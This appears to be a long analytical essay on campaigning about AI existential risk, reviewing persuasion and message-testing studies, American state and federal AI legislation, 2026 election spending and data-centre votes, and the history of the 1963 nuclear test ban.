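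On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

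The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because it can only move a whole range at a time, and a few people crossing a boundary can shift it. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Kestin and Soares's figures show that newcomers to the subject moved most.

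| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The 60% of near-newcomers who moved up in the paper were therefore nine people. The pattern is plausible, since an argument should have most effect on people who haven't heard it. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they had known very little. The self-described experts are too few to show much.

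Kestin and Soares calculate that their result is 3,734 times more likely if people who change their answer tend to raise it than if they are equally likely to raise or lower it. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the rise. People might have raised their answers because they wanted to please the speaker, because the rest of the audience seemed worried, or because they had never before spent an hour thinking about the question. The organisers could have separated some of these causes with a control group, for example by randomly sending half the audience to a sceptic's talk and asking both halves the same questions. The paper discusses several limitations but does not mention the lack of a control group.

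The audience was also unusual because everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Of the audience, 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were more sceptical than those who answered both, the matched group would seem easier to persuade than the audience as a whole.

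Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and his institute exists partly to spread the book's conclusion, so there is reason to be cautious about the study's design and interpretation. The paper does, however, report the two experts who moved away from his view. It also treats the audience's increased confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But confidence rose most among people who had known little beforehand, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, and an hour with a persuasive speaker could easily make newcomers overconfident.

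### How small and how lasting the effects usually are

The Harvard survey did not contact respondents again a month later, so it did not test whether persuasion lasted that long. The American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have done much of the best research on whether persuasion lasts. They study deep canvassing, a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and offers a personal story in return. In 2015 they helped expose irregularities in a celebrated study of such conversations, which the journal *Science* then retracted, and they went on to test the method themselves.

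In a 2016 trial in Miami, canvassers talked to randomly chosen voters about prejudice against transgender people and to other voters about recycling. Both groups had opened the door to a friendly stranger, so any later difference between them had to come from the subject of the conversation. The follow-up surveys appeared unrelated to the visit, so voters had little reason to give answers that would please the canvasser. Among 501 voters, the conversations about prejudice reduced it, and the effect was still there three months later.

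Broockman and Kalla's larger study, published in 2020, covered 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. When canvassers used only arguments, attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants did not change. When they also exchanged stories with voters, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months. That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd.

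That is an impressive result for a short conversation, but it would be hard to repeat across a whole country. If 100 conversations produce 3 new supporters, a campaign would need more than 3 million conversations to gain 100,000. The canvassers in the study averaged about 30 conversations each, so at that rate the campaign would need over 100,000 canvassers.

Ordinary campaigning usually does worse. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American elections and concluded that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on how people voted in general elections. Campaigns sometimes changed minds months before the vote, but the change had faded by election day. Much of any shift in opinion measured on the night of a lecture will therefore probably disappear.

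Changing minds about AI could be easier than in a general election, because most voters already have a party, while many people have no firm opinion about superintelligence. But people who form an opinion in an hour may also drop it when they hear the next speaker. Deep canvassing would also be awkward to use for extinction, because it depends on personal experience. A parent can talk about a son who confides in a chatbot, but no one has personal experience of human extinction.

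### Jobs, children and extinction compared

Campaigners who argue against leading with extinction most often cite an experiment that compares messages with each other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages from the 18 and picked the most and the least compelling.

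Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst of the six themes for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so campaigners can probably word those in several ways without lowering their scores much.

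This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures relative preference. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst, all divided by the number of times they see it. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores balance out around zero whether all 18 messages are powerful or all are useless. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 5. If everybody sensed that difference, the jobs message could win every comparison between the two, even though using it would gain the campaign only one extra signature per hundred people.

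The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. A message could win without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence could do the same to any other theme. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the theme mattered more than the style of message, but acknowledge that further testing could change the conclusions.

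Social Change Lab ran a stricter test in Britain in March 2026. It assigned 3,467 adults at random to read about different harms from AI, 11 in all, and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index of willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

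Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods, so that result is fairly credible. Jobs, however, came first in the American test and did only moderately well in the British one. In the American researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which may explain the difference. The theme people choose as most compelling may therefore be a poor guide to what they will campaign about.

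The British petition results may not separate the themes very precisely. If the readers were split evenly among the 11 harms, each group would have about 315 people. If a quarter of them signed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points. A score of 14 doesn't mean that extinction produced about a seventh as many signatures as environmental harm, because the index covers willingness as well as signing. Social Change Lab itself warned, in its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people in the real world.

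In another experiment, Brodeur tested messages about AI and the environment and found that negative ones increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. This should worry campaigns that work hard to recruit eminent scientists, though the public may respond differently to a scientist's warning about extinction than to one about AI's electricity use.

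Researchers also need to measure action separately from opinion. Earlier work had found that chatbots have large effects on attitudes, but it was unclear whether they could get people to take consequential action, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people. Most experiments on warnings about AI also leave it unclear whether the warnings lead people to act.

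Average scores can also hide a message's effect on the people who matter most to a movement. If one reader in 200 hears about extinction and volunteers every weekend for the next two years, while the other 199 turn away, the message will score badly in a survey but could still be the best way to recruit organisers. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to saying this in a footnote, where they observe that people already in AI safety responded to warnings of mortal danger and are probably unusual. A campaign looking for 50 committed volunteers might therefore need a different message from one looking for 50,000 signatures.

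### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction campaigns have long objected that frightening stories about the future distract from biased algorithms, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep differences in tone from affecting the results.

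The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest but remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group in the third experiment, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

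Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction stories make readers care less about AI's immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction came from their second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, but this effect also weakened in the third.

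A few headlines have much less influence than years of news coverage, and the attention of policymakers and funders matters as well as that of readers. A minister has a limited number of civil servants, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

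*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported in policy and public debate too, since attention to current harms held steady or grew while discussion of extinction increased. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, and current harms might have received even more attention without the extinction warnings.

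Social Change Lab found that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps the example of a weapon that chooses its own targets helps people picture how extinction could happen, which the word "extinction" alone does not. If so, campaigners can start with a concrete example and still go on to discuss loss of control.

### From one worry to another worry's policy

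Suppose a mother joins a campaign because a chatbot encouraged her daughter to harm herself. She may write letters for years, but her goal is a product that is safe for children. Whether her effort lowers existential risk depends on what the resulting law contains.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that measures adopted in response to suicides linked to chatbots could often help with other AI dangers too. Legislators might adopt safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. An agency whose inspectors know how to test a model for one danger could later test for another. The researchers compare this to environmental policy, which eventually combined worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies. They describe the comparison as a way of thinking, not a prediction, and admit that legislators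 might stop at age limits or parental controls.

Whether such a law would also help prevent loss of control depends on its details. A rule that requires companies to test chatbots before children use them might do nothing about a far more powerful system that a company uses only for its own research, even though loss of control could begin there. Audits and whistleblower protection would help more with such systems if the law covered the whole company.

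Concern about surveillance has already led to strict local laws. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, as a rallying point for activists who got cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, several months before the arrest, so other concerns must have been enough to pass it. The article calls such victories disparate and localised. A ban on police use of facial recognition also does not limit how powerful an AI model a company may build.

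In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from frontier AI developers. Anger over harm to children may have made legislators more willing to regulate the industry in general, but they still had to write the rules on catastrophic risk separately.

None of these experiments followed people from one cause to the other. A campaign group could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly send new visitors to a web page about children or one about extinction, then six months later invite both groups to write to a legislator about binding rules on superintelligence. If the children page attracted ten times as many people, but only 2% of them wrote, compared with 30% of the extinction group, the extinction page would have produced more letters.

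### What to say first

ControlAI and MIRI mention extinction plainly and early because they think it is the main danger, and that people can't make a sensible decision about a danger nobody has described to them. A listener who hears only about jobs would have no reason to want a worldwide halt, since better unemployment insurance would be cheaper. There is also some practical evidence that plain speaking works. About half of the British parliamentarians who were not already supporters signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing, although the only request in the statement was for binding regulation.

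Honesty is the best reason for this approach. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says that a child's suicide after conversations with AI "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". Trippenbach and colleagues care about these deaths and want laws that would prevent more of them. But a bereaved parent who read that sentence in a paper about building support for other policies could reasonably feel used. Journalists can read the paper too, so a campaign that hides its main worry risks the charge of staged support that Leicht fears.

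Campaigners can start with jobs, children or surveillance without deceiving anyone. A speaker at a school meeting can spend twenty minutes on companion chatbots and then say that she also fears AI systems nobody can control. Many people sincerely worry about both. The parents can decide whether the second worry follows from the first, and those who reject the second may still support an audit law. Starting this way also lets campaigners work with people who would never attend a meeting about human extinction.

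Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that the prospect of extinction makes people feel powerless. They base much of their explanation on terror management theory, which holds that people who think about death defend their existing beliefs and push the subject away. They concede that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. Many Labs 4, a large project that repeated a classic experiment on thoughts of death, also failed to find the effect the theory predicts. People might instead dismiss a message about extinction simply because they find it implausible.

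Social Change Lab's trial provides better evidence. Anger, concern for other people and a sense that the harm was close predicted willingness to act, while anxiety and fatalism did not. These are correlations, so making someone angrier wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to act. But they fit a common reaction to extinction warnings, which is to believe them, feel awful and do nothing. Wiblin addressed his November 2026 list of projects to people who "feel powerless to make a difference".

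In an Oxford master's dissertation that tested messages on 1,200 Americans, fear was a major driver of support for a pause. Support for regulation, however, seemed to depend more on whether people thought it would work than on fear. These findings are compatible with Social Change Lab's, since saying in a survey that you support a pause takes much less effort than joining a campaign for one.

This suggests a change that people on either side of the dispute could make. Videos about superintelligence usually spend most of their time on how the disaster would happen. They might persuade more viewers if they spent some of that time on how governments could prevent the disaster, for instance by inspecting chip factories and data centres. Viewers who learn of a remedy as well as the danger have a reason to call their representative.

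## Whether public opinion changes AI policy

Campaigners ask viewers to call their representatives about superintelligence. Whether these calls make any difference depends on how much politicians care what voters think, which political scientists have studied for decades without agreeing. American AI law since 2024 provides several cases for testing their theories, though most of the laws are too new to judge how well they work.

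### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on company takeovers. Managers care a lot about these rules because a takeover can cost them their jobs, but hardly any voter could describe the rules. The managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics" and sums up his finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

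When voters aren't paying attention, a minister who has to write a technical rule turns to people who understand the subject, and many of them work for the companies concerned. Journalists rely on the same people for explanations, and politicians gain no votes by resisting the companies. Once many voters follow the issue, an ambitious politician can win votes by taking on the companies, whose expertise then counts for less. *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of Culpepper's book, says this shift requires significant and sustained interest from large numbers of voters, so a week of headlines about a rogue AI system might not be enough.

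Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that companies are weaker when they disagree. When large British banks saw that the government would impose reforms on them after the financial crisis, each began fighting for itself. He also accepts that other groups can use quiet politics, as Danish trade unions do very effectively. An AI safety group that gets a clause into a bill through private meetings is doing much the same thing.

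A historical study supports his main claim. A constitutional amendment to let voters elect US senators directly failed in the Senate in 1902 and passed there in 1911. In between, *Cosmopolitan* published a sensational series on corruption, "The Treason of the Senate". According to Good Authority, Dyck and colleagues compared individual senators' votes in the two years and found that big business had become less able to get the votes it wanted. A lot else changed in those nine years, so the articles may explain only part of the shift.

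### Whose preferences count

In a gloomier 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that affluent Americans and business groups had a substantial effect on government policy, while middle-income people had almost none. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, checked whether the government adopted each one within four years, and estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, affluent people and organised interest groups. In a later article defending the study, quoted by the Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence over what their government does". The study also found a strong bias towards keeping existing policy. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time.

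Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the rich win* found that the two groups agreed on more than 90% of the issues in the same data. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that they took opposite sides in only 185 cases, and the middle class won 87 of them (47%). With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so that result is indistinguishable from an even split.

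Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that the statistical test is also flawed because it tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is very hard to tell which one the government is following. Gilens and Page dispute his analysis.

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, considers issues on which middle-income and rich people differ. Suppose 80% of middle-income people and 60% of rich people support one policy, while 40% and 20% support another. The groups differ by 20 points on both, but a government that adopts the first and drops the second pleases both groups. Enns finds that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the rich. He went further in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to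 the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), arguing that Gilens's original result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses once researchers split the data into groups.

These replies are fairly convincing about rich and middle-income voters but less relevant to AI, where the main dispute is between voters and an industry. Middle-income voters who get their way in half of their disagreements with the rich might still lose to OpenAI and Google.

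Culpepper's account predicts that AI companies will get laws they can accept when few voters are paying attention, and will lose when many are. Gilens and Page's study predicts that a large majority in the polls will have little effect on policy unless affluent people or organised groups want the same thing. If critics of that study are right, AI policy should move towards what most people want, though perhaps slowly.

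### Laws on frontier AI in three states

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the most demanding of the four state bills on frontier AI compared below. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Polls commissioned by supporters of regulation found majorities in favour, but presumably few Californians were following the bill.

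Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. In the same month he signed two bills protecting performers from unauthorised digital copies, which the actors' union had campaigned for. The influence of insiders explains the veto better than public opinion does, as Culpepper would predict, since he argues that business lobbying usually prevails on issues the public pays little attention to. But the legislature had passed SB 1047 despite the same lobbying and the same lack of public interest, so a determined legislator can also make headway on such issues.

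After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the group's report for a milder bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Voters were following the issue little more closely than before. SB 53 passed because its supporters had dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies disliked most.

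| Bill | Outcome | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Test for severe dangers, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors every year, face lawsuits over catastrophic harm |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
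| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law resembles California's. It drops that prohibition and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hardly any voters followed the bill, and the governor, the bill's sponsors and the companies settled the content among themselves.

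Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is harder to explain. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Newsom had vetoed a similar requirement two years earlier. Growing public worry about AI in the meantime may have helped. But Illinois legislators normally finish their session at the end of May, so they had probably passed the bill before the Hugging Face incident. None of the leading AI companies has its headquarters in Illinois, and companies that already had to comply with two similar laws had less reason to fight a third. There was no sign of mass demand for audits, so the influence of insiders again seems the better explanation, though this is less certain than for California or New York.

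All three surviving laws address catastrophic risk, and none needed much public concern about it to pass. This is good evidence that such measures can pass without an informed public. It is weaker evidence that stricter measures could, because none of the three laws limits what a company can build, and two passed only after governors had secured milder terms.

### The vote on banning state laws

The federal attempt to override state AI laws began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of about a thousand pages that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have opposed it.

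In the Senate, the ban attracted much more attention. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and the populist right. Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support after an outcry. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

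The ban received moderate public attention at most. Few voters had heard of it, but an attentive minority had, and senators believed that these people would remember. State officials also had their own reason to object, because the ban would have taken away some of their power. But they weren't unanimous, and Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Colorado's governor supported a federal moratorium even though he had signed one of the major state AI laws. The companies were divided too, and Dario Amodei had argued against the ban in *The New York Times*.

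Public pressure and insiders both contributed to this result. It fits Culpepper's theory fairly well, because the ban survived until people noticed it. Gilens and Page could reply that governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups are organised interests, not average citizens. The win was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a step that needed no Senate vote.

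### A popular slowdown that the president opposed

Policy does not always follow public opinion, and the best example is the proposed AI slowdown. By September 2026, large majorities of Americans and the heads of several leading AI companies wanted a slowdown, but Trump opposed it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to what the public told pollsters it wanted. None had become law by 4 December,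 but bills often take years, so the delay alone doesn't show that Congress ignored the public. The president's opposition to a slowdown is better evidence of how much public opinion affects policy, because he chose that position.

Low salience explains why the decision did him so little political harm. About two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but in November hardly any voters gave AI as the main reason for their vote. Under Culpepper's theory, a president can safely ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. Low salience doesn't explain why he wanted to ignore the majority, though, since a president with nothing to lose either way could as easily have agreed with it.

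The industry's election spending is a weak explanation for Trump's position. Vice President Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris in February 2025, six months before the largest pro-industry network of political committees existed. Earlier donations and private lobbying may have mattered more. The industry's aims in 2026 are also unclear. Altman had agreed with the call for a slowdown, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to a network that campaigns for light regulation.

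Governments can also favour AI companies because they depend on them for growth. Culpepper calls this structural power, citing American technology firms in Ireland and German carmakers in Hungary. Kraus gives the example of France, which proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022 but had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules by late 2023. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron, had warned that the Act could kill the company. Macron had long wanted to support French start-ups, so he may have needed little persuading. Trump did not cause the change, which came just as AI was becoming widely known.

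Trump gives fear of China as his reason, and it fits his administration's behaviour since early 2025. In the poll that Fortune reports, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was highly important for the government to focus on competing with China on AI. Far more said so about keeping AI under human control. So the China argument seems to persuade leaders more than voters, as one would expect when few voters are paying attention. But a president can also cite China to justify a policy that he prefers for other reasons, such as investment or a dislike of regulation. If China agreed to a verifiable slowdown, Trump's response would be a good test of whether China is his real reason.

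The most plausible account combines two of these explanations. Trump opposed a slowdown because of China and the industry's value to the economy, and the issue's low salience meant that opposing it did him little political harm. If that is right, raising the issue's salience would do him more political harm but might not change his position, particularly since he can't run for president again. He could also veto any of the three federal proposals, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

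### Election money

Two networks of AI-focused political committees spent heavily on the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

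Leading the Future aimed in part to punish state legislators who sponsored AI rules, as Stan describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Its main target was Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York City. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

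Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept one critic out of Congress without getting a friendlier candidate in his place. Other state legislators may still have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill is risky, which could matter more to the industry than the seat. But they also saw a safety group spend nearly twice as much defending Bores as the industry spent attacking him.

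After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

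A political committee can make itself look powerful by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, did this. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races called by the next morning. However, crypto accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' spending, so these defeats mostly reflect the results of crypto's spending.

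The election results may not show much about the influence of money either. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported, which suggests that a bad year for Republicans mattered more than anyone's position on AI. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign advertising has almost no average effect in general elections. If the industry gets its way in the next Congress, it will probably be through lobbying rather than through the candidates it helped elect.

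### What anger over data centres has produced

In July 2026 Governor Hochul stopped construction of large data centres in New York for up to a year, the first such pause by any state. The legislature had already passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but she chose to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order covers sites of more than 50 megawatts that don't yet have permits. *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (The Real Deal, 2026) reports that residents had been objecting to these projects for some time. Business groups warned that the pause could hurt the state's economy (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*), but she went ahead four months before she faced re-election.

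Public pressure explains this decision better than insider influence does. The same governor had softened the RAISE Act, which few voters knew about, seven months before she overruled business on an issue they knew about. This is close to a direct comparison of quiet and noisy politics, and it supports Culpepper's theory. However, the two decisions weren't equally hard, since a governor can lift a temporary order much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

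Voters in other states were just as hostile to data centres. Ohio had 21 of the 41 local measures on the ballot in November, and towns such as Granville and Piqua approved outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. A Texan organiser said rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and giving billions to data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

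Voters' complaints about data centres are mostly about money, land use and local control, as Betz reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years. Some voters may also have wanted to slow AI itself, but the measures don't address what data centres are used for. New York's order gives officials time to write environmental standards and rules on how data centres supply their own energy, but a company that meets them could then train any model it liked there.

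ControlAI doesn't support data centre moratoriums. If some towns turn a company away, it can still build in another town or abroad. A ban covering most suitable sites would slow AI companies down, because they need enormous amounts of computing power. That might give safety researchers more time, but local bans in ten states are far from covering most suitable sites.

Public pressure has so far mostly produced rules on other issues, while the laws on catastrophic risk have come from legislators, experts and advocacy groups working with little public attention. Anger over data centres could still contribute to existential safety indirectly. Chow credits it with helping the Democrats win control of Congress, and two of the three federal proposals on frontier AI come from Democrats. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from companies without the president's consent. Senator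 Ed Markey has joked that technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). But members who campaigned on electricity prices made no promises about superintelligence, so safety groups will have to persuade them to work on it.

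## What earlier campaigns against dangerous technologies achieved

American AI laws are too new to show what a long campaign can achieve, so both sides also draw on the history of older technologies. Campaigners recall the marches against nuclear weapons. People who prefer to work privately can reply that a small circle of scientists and strategists came up with the ideas behind some of the nuclear treaties.

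In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest raised the chance of restraint in several such cases. The estimates are 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops and 20 to 40 for President Reagan's turn towards arms control, but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. These are personal judgements, and all except the one on crops rest on two to four hours of research each. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, also chose technologies whose opponents might have had some influence, so the cases can show that protest sometimes works but not how often.

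### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In early 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, nearly twice as powerful as the testers had expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them. A petition started by Japanese women collected 32 million signatures against nuclear weapons. The tests continued, and in 1959 radioactive material was found in American wheat and milk. Groups such as the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and, later, Women Strike for Peace campaigned for a ban.

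*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reconstructs the treaty negotiations from declassified records. Experts had a large part in them. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers argued that a ban would preserve the American lead in weapons design. An international conference of scientists then concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated, but they could not agree on inspections. Small earthquakes resemble underground tests, and American analysts made the problem look worse by overestimating how often they occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

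The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and later withdrew the offer. In July 1963 the negotiators stopped trying to ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and agreed in less than two weeks to ban the rest.

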